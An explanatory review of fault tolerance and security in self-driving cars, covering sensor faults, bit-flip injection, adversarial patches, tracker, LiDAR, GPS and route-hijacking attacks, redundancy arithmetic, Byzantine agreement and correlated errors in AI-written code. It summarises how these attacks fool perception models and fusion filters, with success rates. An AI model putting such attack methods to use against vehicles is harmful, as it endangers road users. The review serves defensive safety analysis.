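On average, LiDAR faults caused violations in 51 to 95 of the 100 scenarios, and camera faults in 0.2 to 34.2. The difference was largest for a tilted sensor, which caused violations in an average of 0.6 scenarios when it was the camera and 95 when it was the LiDAR. Apollo relies on LiDAR for distances, so it could correct for a tilted camera but not for a tilted LiDAR. A tilt also shifts all the LiDAR points together, whereas the 80 altered points in the Autoware tests left most points correct. Some camera faults mattered only in particular situations. A reddish colour cast made Apollo stop at green lights, and a yellowish one made it mistake yellow lights for green.

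FADE searched for bad cases, and random settings produced fewer, so the figure of 95 is not an estimate of how often a tilted LiDAR would cause trouble on real trips. The violations also included blocking traffic and failing to reach the destination, which are less serious than a collision. But Tian and colleagues reproduced many of the failures on a real car, using cardboard boxes as other road users. For the five kinds of fault they tried, between 60% and 92% of the selected cases recurred on average. This is good evidence that the failures were not just quirks of the simulator, although the researchers had chosen faults that caused bad results in simulation.

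A sensor that goes silent can have a very different effect from a noisy one. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) describes 50 Autoware runs in CARLA, covering five sensor signals, two types of fault and five places on a city route. Another 25 runs with normal sensor noise all ended safely. The faults had these effects:

| Signal | Silent | Severe noise |
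|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | car drives on until it collides | car stops |
| Gyroscope (rate of turn) | car completes the route | car swerves, with some collisions |
| Accelerometer, orientation or satellite positioning | car completes the route | car completes the route |

For the gyroscope, unlike the LiDAR, missing data was safer than noisy data. When the gyroscope's values were missing, the software worked out the car's heading by matching LiDAR data to a map, but when they were noisy, it used them and steered by a wrong heading.

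These results depend heavily on the set-up. The camera did not work in this version of Autoware, so it could not make up for a lost LiDAR. Satellite positioning might matter more on an open motorway, which has fewer landmarks for LiDAR to match. Most combinations also had only one run, so the pattern is more informative than any failure rate calculated from it.

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) compares their answers to driving questions with clean and corrupted images. The scores barely changed, but this may not show fault tolerance, because the models could also produce plausible answers from the text alone. A model that largely ignores the camera will do well in any test where only the camera is faulty, and it may also overlook a pedestrian when the camera is working. The experiment did not test flipped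 bits, and ignoring the camera would not protect a model from those.

### What a low average can hide

Random faults can look harmless on average even if a few of them are very dangerous. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, demonstrated this with OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. A network of this kind offers over 53 billion possible double-bit flips. The researchers searched for pairs of bits that would make the car accelerate or steer wrongly, then flipped them in CARLA either at a random time or when the car was already close to another vehicle or a lane edge:

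| Bits | Time of the flip | Car too close to the one ahead | Car leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random | risky moment | 0.5% | 1% |
| Selected | random | 31% | 68% |
| Selected | risky moment | 42% | 76% |

The choice of bits accounted for most of the difference between the search and the random trials, and the harmful bits were mostly exponent and sign bits. Timing mattered less, but the comparison understates its importance because the "random" times all fell in a period when the car was moving fast and getting closer to the one ahead. The random trials also flipped only sign bits, so some of the difference may be due to exponent flips rather than to the search.

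A random fault would probably hit such a pair very rarely, so the 42% and 76% are not failure rates for ordinary hardware. An attacker who could choose the bits, however, would not depend on chance. Standard error-correcting memory would also detect a double flip, even if it could not repair it, and the car could then switch to a backup. The experiment is more relevant to a car that lacks this protection or does not act on the warning.

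These injection rates all assume that a fault has already occurred, so they are of little use for judging safety without an estimate of how often faults happen. According to Jha and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires a self-driving car's main chip to have fewer than 10 residual failures per billion hours at the highest safety level. Suppose a GPU has a one-off fault every 100,000 hours (an invented figure), and 0.4% of these faults lead to an accident or a large deviation, as in their experiment. The result is 40 dangerous failures per billion hours, four times the limit. But the scenes in their experiment were all risky. If a car spends only 1% of its time in such scenes and the faults are harmless otherwise, the rate drops to 0.4, well within the limit. Deciding which estimate is closer to the truth requires data on how often the hardware fails and how often the car is in danger, which fault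 injection alone does not provide.

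## When does deceiving a sensor change what a vehicle does?

A false sensor reading changes what a vehicle does if it lasts until the vehicle has to act and the software that combines readings over time or across sensors does not cancel it. Many published attacks do not meet both conditions. Researchers have usually measured how often an attack fools one component, such as the program that finds stop signs in camera images, but an attack can often fool that component without affecting the driving. Some attacks, however, exploit the software that normally filters out bad readings, and these can do more harm than the false reading would have done alone.

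### Altered objects, false echoes and false satellites

Neural networks that recognise objects can be sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can compute such a pattern, print it and stick it on an object, so that the detector misses the object or reports one that isn't there. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews 21 papers in which attacks caused vehicles to drive incorrectly. In one, patches that looked like dirt on the road misled a car's lane-centring system. In another, the attackers projected images of people and traffic signs onto flat surfaces. These projections don't rely on a quirk in the network, because they really do look like people and signs.

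A LiDAR registers laser light as reflections from its surroundings, so an attacker with a laser can add false objects or overwrite real ones. Mirrors can do the same without electronics by redirecting the sensor's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware and triggered hazardous driving.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from weak radio signals. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a stronger false signal can take over the receiver. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 cases of this, affecting 1,311 civilian ship systems in Russia since 2016.

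### Why a car may stop for a sign its detector missed

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three well-known methods of hiding stop signs from four object detectors. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then reproduced these detection rates in a simulator, where a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

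The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector about 45% of the time on average and 71% in the best case, but none made the car run the sign in any setting where it stopped for an ordinary one.

A missed detection may not change what a vehicle does, partly because the tracker keeps a list of objects from frame to frame. With Apollo's settings, it adds an object after four detections in a row and removes it only after six misses in a row. If a detector misses a sign in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in six given frames is about one in a million.

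The effect of an attack also depends on distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so an attack has to make the tracker lose a stop sign before the car gets that close. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 had an overall success rate of 53%, but most of the misses it caused were at longer distances, where they mattered less. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames.

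Some of those misses had little to do with the attack. The 71% figure is for an older detector, YOLOv2, which had trouble with ordinary signs too:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine distance bands, YOLOv2 missed the altered sign 71% of the time and the ordinary sign 66% of the time. The attack made a substantial difference only within 10 m, which is too late to matter at these speeds.

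The absence of violations also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, but at 3.4 m/s² it needs 36 m, so it must recognise the sign from further away. With this gentler braking, one of the original attacks made the car fail to stop at the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns for the distances that matter for braking, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs without any redesign, though the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across combinations of detector and speed. A detector's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on driving, which it can overstate or understate.

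Some of the same researchers later tested production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, using four models from major brands. Only two combinations hid the sign from the car, each in all three trials. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% against detectors that the attacks were not designed for.

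The researchers suspect that memory is a major reason for the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, even if they had detected it for only a second, and dropped it only when they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car might detect it, but a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time will hide it all ten times in only 35% of cases, whereas a fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time will be detected at least once in 65% of cases. Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because both successful attacks were on a car that had it, and the one car without it resisted every attack.

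### Attacks on the tracker

In *ControlLoc* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues exploited the tracker's memory by putting a printed patch on the back of a car. The patch made the detector report the car slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matched this shifted position to the car it was already following and inferred that the car was moving sideways. When the detector later reported the correct position, that position no longer matched the tracker's prediction, so the false movement could continue for dozens of frames. In tests on recorded drives, the attack needed fewer than three frames on average to take effect, whereas hiding the car by fooling the detector alone would require success in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames.

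The team then ran Apollo in a simulator at 20 and 40 km/h. In one scenario, a parked car seemed to move into the lane, and Apollo made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of runs. In the other, the car ahead seemed to move out of the lane, and Apollo hit it in 71.3% of runs. Neither outcome occurred without the patch. The often-quoted system-level figure of 81.3% is the average of these two rates, so it is not a collision rate.

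Even 71.3% probably overestimates the success rate of the whole attack. Ma and colleagues fed Apollo false positions obtained by filming a real car, rather than simulating the patch itself. The patch worked in 77.5% of the filmed trials. In dim light, the parked-car version worked in 70% of filmed trials but caused a stop in 95% of simulated runs, which suggests that the simulations started from trials in which the patch had worked. If so, the success rate for the whole attack is nearer 0.775 × 0.813, or 63%. The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the detector.

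This is still far from zero, and it differs from the stop-sign result mostly because the attacks were designed differently. The original stop-sign patterns had to defeat the tracker in frame after frame, while *ControlLoc* put a false speed into the tracker, which then carried the error forward. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for tracking and braking distance, their own attack succeeded about as often as *ControlLoc* caused collisions.

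Prediction software can amplify an error in a similar way. *SoK* considers an attacker who uses a laser to create a false car in LiDAR data. A false car directly ahead would trigger hard braking, but placing one within 5 m of a modern sensor is difficult. A more distant one that appears to be moving is easier to create, and the prediction software may predict that it will cross the victim's path.

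### When sensor fusion helps and when it backfires

Sensor fusion means combining several sensors into one estimate. To find its position, a self-driving car typically combines satellite positioning, LiDAR data matched to a map, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The usual method is a Kalman filter. It predicts the car's position from its last estimate and its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. For a single coordinate, the calculation is

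new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

The filter moves its estimate from the prediction toward the measurement by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the difference between them, where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. The less certain the prediction is relative to the measurement, the further the estimate moves. Suppose a false satellite position is 0.5 m from the prediction and the filter is set for a typical satellite error of 0.3 m. If the prediction's typical error is 0.1 m, K is 0.1 and the estimate moves by 5 cm. If the prediction's typical error is 0.3 m, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves by 25 cm. Many filters also discard a measurement that is too far from the prediction, by comparing the squared difference with P + R.

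Shen and colleagues tested the filter in Apollo on data from a real four-minute drive. For each ten-second window, they searched for the false satellite positions that would shift the filter's position estimate the furthest. In 76% of the windows, even these could not shift the estimate by the 0.9 m needed to take the car off a local road. The filter received five LiDAR positions for every satellite position, so it soon corrected small shifts. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm.

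In 14% of the windows, however, the shift exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. This tended to happen when both the filter's estimate and the LiDAR matching were unusually uncertain. The filter then gave more weight to the false satellite positions, which pulled its estimate away from the true position. Eventually the correct LiDAR positions were so far from the estimate that the filter discarded them as errors, and the false signal then determined the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

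The researchers designed an attack that waits for such a moment and tested it on six recorded drives. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it shifted the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen in advance, the averages were 84% and 81%. The attacker would have to follow the victim and track its position accurately. Recorded data can't show how a real car would respond, but modelling that response changed the success rates by less than 4%.

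The car would drift in the opposite direction from the error in its estimated position. If the filter places the car too far right, the steering moves it left to correct for an offset that does not exist. The perception software in this design detects only obstacles and does not check the car's position in the lane, so it would not prevent the drift even if it worked perfectly. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence for this reason.

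*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that an attacker can also evade fusion filters, which combine satellite positions with other data, by keeping the false satellite track consistent with the car's real movements and the road network.

LiDAR, which corrected the satellite errors in most of Apollo's windows, can also be attacked. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), laser attacks on real ground vehicles caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular LiDAR positioning methods. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where there are many features to match, but that a newer version with moving false points works much better there. Their defence detects the attack and limits the drift using inertial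 sensors, which do not depend on external light or radio signals.

Fusing camera and LiDAR data gives no protection if one object deceives both sensors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 3D-printed traffic cone, shaped to look broken, that neither camera nor LiDAR detected. The attacks in their review were split fairly evenly between systems that fuse different types of sensor and systems that don't. The even split doesn't show that the two kinds of system are equally vulnerable, because researchers chose which systems to attack and the review included only attacks that affected the driving.

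### Hardware tests and route hijacking in 2026

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared several attacks on small research vehicles that drive at 1 to 2 m/s and steer using a single camera. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Only one attack deceived the sensor from outside, by projecting false lane lines onto the floor. It changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the study's scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker altered the steering commands directly. All the other attacks, including this one on the steering commands, assumed that the attacker was already inside the car's software, so they are a different kind of tampering.

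The false lines barely changed computing load or frame rate, so a performance monitor would probably miss them. The test confirms that a projection can affect real steering through a real camera. But the vehicle had no second sensor to check the camera against, and a change in steering does not necessarily take a vehicle out of its lane.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to lead a car to the wrong destination without causing a crash. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen that shows patterns designed to influence the victim's steering. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and software then selects the next pattern. In the CARLA simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes for each of two driving models that rely mainly on a camera. Across both models, it succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and on 20 of 26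 with three.

After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only about three-quarters of the time, yet 87% of the hijackings succeeded. This is the reverse of the stop-sign result, probably because the attacker had feedback and could correct for a pattern that failed, just as a car's control loop corrects an occasional bad reading. The victims also received satellite positions and route information, but these usually did not bring them back to the planned route.

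The hijacked cars ran no red lights. Their only recorded offences were at two of five stop signs, where they stopped once but did not stop again after the attacker moved off. A safety system that detects only imminent collisions would therefore have little to respond to. Weather was more of an obstacle. The researchers tested a route in 14 conditions, and the attack failed twice in heavy rain and once when low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

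The physical test was much more limited, using two toy-sized cars indoors and a phone as the screen. The patterns turned the victim car's wheels an average of about 20° left or 13° right, but the car's only task was to drive straight, so there was no route to hijack.

Driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path are vulnerable too. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop tests on Alpamayo1 and 48% on its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Some of the drives were unsafe even without an attack, so these are not rates of additional accidents.

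### From simulators to public roads

Most of the evidence that deceiving a sensor can cause a crash comes from simulators, because researchers can let a simulated car crash at full speed. The weak point is usually the link between the physical trick and the simulated car. The stop-sign study and *ControlLoc* both measured the detector's errors on real footage, which is better than inventing them, but a real camera would record a different scene once the car had reacted.

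Small vehicles include that link, but they leave out much of what decides the outcome on a road. A small car moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² stops in 16 cm, so it can usually stop in time even if it detects a sign late. Many small vehicles also lack the tracking and sensor fusion that an attack on a full-size car would have to overcome.

Tests on full-size cars are the most realistic, but researchers have to keep them safe. Wang and colleagues drove their four production cars at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked the dashboard display, not whether the cars braked. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at that speed and about three seconds at 35 mph, so the software had roughly seven times as long to find each sign as it would at 35 mph. The test may therefore understate the danger at normal speeds.

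Earlier LiDAR spoofing tests had taken place at very low speeds, so Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that follows a moving vehicle and aims a laser at its LiDAR. They made objects disappear from the LiDAR data of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, with success rates of at least 96%. When they separately tested object removal on a vehicle running Autoware, they kept to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The faster test shows that the attack can deceive a real LiDAR at normal road speeds, but it doesn't show that the car would then crash.

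None of these studies documents an attack of this kind on a car in ordinary public traffic. They tested attacks and did not search for incidents, so they can't rule one out. Such an attack might also be hard to recognise, because a projected image leaves no physical trace and an unnecessary emergency stop looks much the same whether an attacker or an ordinary perception error caused it.

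## How much redundancy is needed, and when does voting fail?

Three units can outvote one faulty unit if the other two are right and every voter receives the same three outputs. Four units are needed if the faulty one may send different values to different recipients. No number is enough if the units share a mistake, and experiments with human programmers and AI models show that shared mistakes are common.

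### Two sensors or three

With two sensors, a system can detect that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. That is enough if the system can safely operate without either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long, since the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Requiring two units to agree causes more interruptions, because if each works 99% of the time, both work only 98% of the time.

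A system that has to keep operating after a fault needs a third unit. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 10.0, 10.1 and 50 m. The mean is 23.4 m, which is far from every reading, but the median is 10.1 m. If only one of three readings is wrong, the median always lies within the range of the two correct ones. The mean can fall any distance outside that range, because it shifts by a third of the error.

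The median is safe only when correct answers lie close together. Suppose three programs plan a path around a stationary van. One steers 5° left, another steers 5° right, and a faulty one drives straight ahead. The median is straight ahead, into the van. For outputs like these, the voter has to check whether any two match within some tolerance, and trigger a fallback action if none do. A narrow tolerance causes needless fallbacks, while a wide one lets errors through. Voting can also fail because of timing, as on Qantas flight 72, where the computers resumed using a rejected sensor too soon.

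### The arithmetic of majority voting

Let R be the probability that one unit works for a whole trip. A majority of three works if all three units work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. There are three possible pairs, each with probability R²(1 − R), so the total is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.99, voting cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, a 34-fold improvement. But voting helps only when each unit is right more than half the time. At R = 0.5 it makes no difference, and at R = 0.4 the majority is right only 35% of the time.

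The formula also assumes that the voter never fails. A voter that fails once in 1,000 trips would add 10 failures per 10,000 trips, more than three times as many as the units cause. Designers therefore keep voters very simple or use more than one.

The most fragile assumption is that the units fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all of them at once. Each unit then fails on its own with probability 0.009, and all fail together with probability 0.001. The chance that the system fails is roughly

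0.001 + 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

That is 12 in 10,000, so the improvement drops from about 34-fold to about 8-fold. Adding more units hardly helps:

| Units | Failures per 10,000 trips, all independent | Failures per 10,000 trips, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, no number of units can improve reliability more than tenfold. A designer with three units should therefore usually look for shared causes before buying two more. Shared causes can be purely physical. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

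### Agreement despite Byzantine faults

Redundant computers often each run their own voter, so that no single voter's failure can bring down the system. A Byzantine fault can then make the voters reach different results. Suppose computer A votes to brake and computer B votes not to, while a faulty computer C sends "brake" to A and "don't brake" to B. A counts two votes to one for braking, and B counts two to one against.

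Lamport and colleagues proved that three participants can't reliably solve this problem by exchanging ordinary messages. In their version, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they received. Loyal lieutenants must always do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

Suppose lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but lieutenant 2 says the order was to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is a traitor, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so he must attack then too. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

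A fourth participant solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each forwards it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three copies. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the other two still has two correct copies. If the commander sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same set of orders and make the same choice.

In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f participants and so tolerate one traitor among them, which is impossible. The number of messages also rises quickly. Lamport and colleagues' method takes 9 messages to distribute one value with one traitor among four participants, and 156 with two among seven.

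Digital signatures change this because nobody can forge the sender's signature. If lieutenant 2 shows lieutenant 1 a signed order to retreat, the commander must have signed it. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this by exchanging them, and both take an agreed default action, such as retreating. Three participants can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number.

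The number of units therefore depends on the goal:

| Goal | One fault | Two faults | f faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the outputs disagree | 2 | 3 | f + 1 |
| Outvote the faulty units, if every voter gets the same outputs | 3 | 5 | 2f + 1 |
| Agree on one value, unsigned messages | 4 | 7 | 3f + 1 |
| Agree on one value, signed messages | 3 | 4 | f + 2 |

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because if a broken sensor signs a false distance, every computer will agree on it. The proof for unsigned messages also assumes that the network delivers every message, identifies its sender and makes missing messages detectable. An attacker with access to a car's internal network might be able to violate all three assumptions.

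### How many attacked sensors a system can tolerate

A vehicle's sensors measure different things, so their number alone doesn't determine how many attacked sensors it can tolerate. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensors' readings over time determine its state uniquely. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved that, in their model, a system can recover its state despite s attacked sensors if and only if it stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

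A car on a straight road needs to know its position and speed. It has ten speed sensors and two position sensors, a satellite receiver and a LiDAR. Either position sensor is enough on its own, since the change in position gives the speed. The speed sensors can't determine position even together, because a car can travel at 20 m/s anywhere on the road. To tolerate one attacked sensor, the car must still be able to determine both its position and speed after any two sensors are removed. It doesn't meet this requirement, because removing both position sensors leaves only speed readings.

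An attacker can exploit this by adding a constant 20 m to every satellite position. The LiDAR then puts the car at 100 m and the satellite receiver puts it at 120 m. Both readings are consistent with all ten speed sensors, so nothing shows which is right. A third position sensor would help here, unlike an eleventh speed sensor. Baidu's Apollo was in a similar situation when false satellite signals took over its filter, because LiDAR was its only other source of absolute position.

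The number is 2s rather than s because any s sensors might be false, and the remaining sensors have to distinguish the true state from one in which a different set of s sensors is false. Recovery is therefore impossible once half of the sensors are under attack.

The theorem covers linear systems with a known model and assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the condition guarantees exact recovery only without noise. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker could still hide a small error within the noise. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the result to attacked actuators, again requiring a margin of twice the number attacked. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. For example, with 20 sensors, of which three may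 be false, there are 38,760 ways to remove six.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

One form of design diversity in software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the versions vote. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. N-version programming works as well as the formula above predicts only if the versions fail independently.

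To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

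Many of the shared failures came from similar misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, several also forgot that two of the points can lie in opposite directions from the third, at an angle of 180°, as well as in the same direction, at 0°.

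Advocates of diverse software objected, including Algirdas Avižienis, whose definitions of fault, error and failure are still used in the field. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their arguments at length. Avižienis called the students' programming process "casual" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. His own group's experiment found 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them.

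Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The rival experiment had not tested whether failures were independent. NASA tested this with 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one Avižienis recommended, and also found that the failures were not independent. Sloppy programming alone is therefore unlikely to explain the students' result.

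Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voter gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar. If two of three programs fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the voter can at least detect a problem. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure because the system no longer does its job. The more useful view depends on the machine. Detecting a disagreement helps in a car that can pull over, but an aircraft may have no safe way to do without an answer. Joseph's argument also doesn't help with yes-or-no decisions, because any two wrong answers are identical.

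Voting still helped in the students' experiment, reducing the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 for a single program to 0.4 in 10,000 for three, about a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have built a system safer than a single program, but would have greatly overestimated how safe it was.

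Testing can't easily close this gap. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems require. For example, the limit for a self-driving car's main chip is 10 failures per billion hours, or one in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation.

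### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

AI has made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, but those versions still don't fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the students', but one very poor program accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number, so the comparison makes the agents look better than it should.

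The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' models shared this mistake. Among 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

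Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 that Ron and colleagues report. Two of the three programs in these groups probably had the same circle mistake, so voting removed rarer errors but not that one.

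A broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 language models to write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup matters most.

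Models also tend to make the same mistakes on tasks other than coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

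Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, because overlapping failures include cases where two programs fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement among accurate models, since two good models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make voting more or less effective.

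Correlated errors weaken averaging as well as voting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts, or about 1.2 for these three models. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people's forecasts are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, a designer who asks three models to check a decision, or builds a team of AI agents to check one another, should not treat their opinions as independent.

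### Voting compared with other designs for self-driving cars

Three complete driving systems and a voter are not necessarily the safest use of redundant parts. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. The study, in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, used a probabilistic model rather than real cars:

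| Design | Main parts | Typical response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | three complete driving channels and two voters | drives on with the remaining channels |
| Shared monitor | a main system, a fallback system and one monitor for both | stops after any single failure |
| Layered | a main and a fallback system, each with its own monitor | drives on while the main layer works |
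| AD-EYE | a main channel, and a second one that sets limits and provides a fallback | usually stops early |

In the model, each complex part, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails once every 100,000 hours on average, and 12.5% of these failures have a common cause. When a driving channel fails, it stops sending commands in 70% of cases and sends unsafe ones in the other 30%. If the system can't reach a decision, it carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time.

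The layered design was the safest overall during the 35,000 hours the model covered. Triple redundancy kept the car driving longest, but this gave further failures time to accumulate. Two faulty channels might then agree on an unsafe command, which Drago and colleagues call a "bad majority". The voters might also have only one channel left and follow it even if it was faulty. The designs that stop early drove for less time but were more likely to eventually stop safely.

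How well triple redundancy performed also depended heavily on how often healthy channels disagreed. The three channels use different software to avoid making the same mistakes, so they may choose different but equally safe paths. When this happened no more than once every 100,000 hours, triple redundancy was the best design for keeping the car moving. When it happened once every 10,000 hours, triple redundancy was the worst of the four designs, both for safety and for keeping the car moving, because each disagreement triggered an emergency manoeuvre that could fail.

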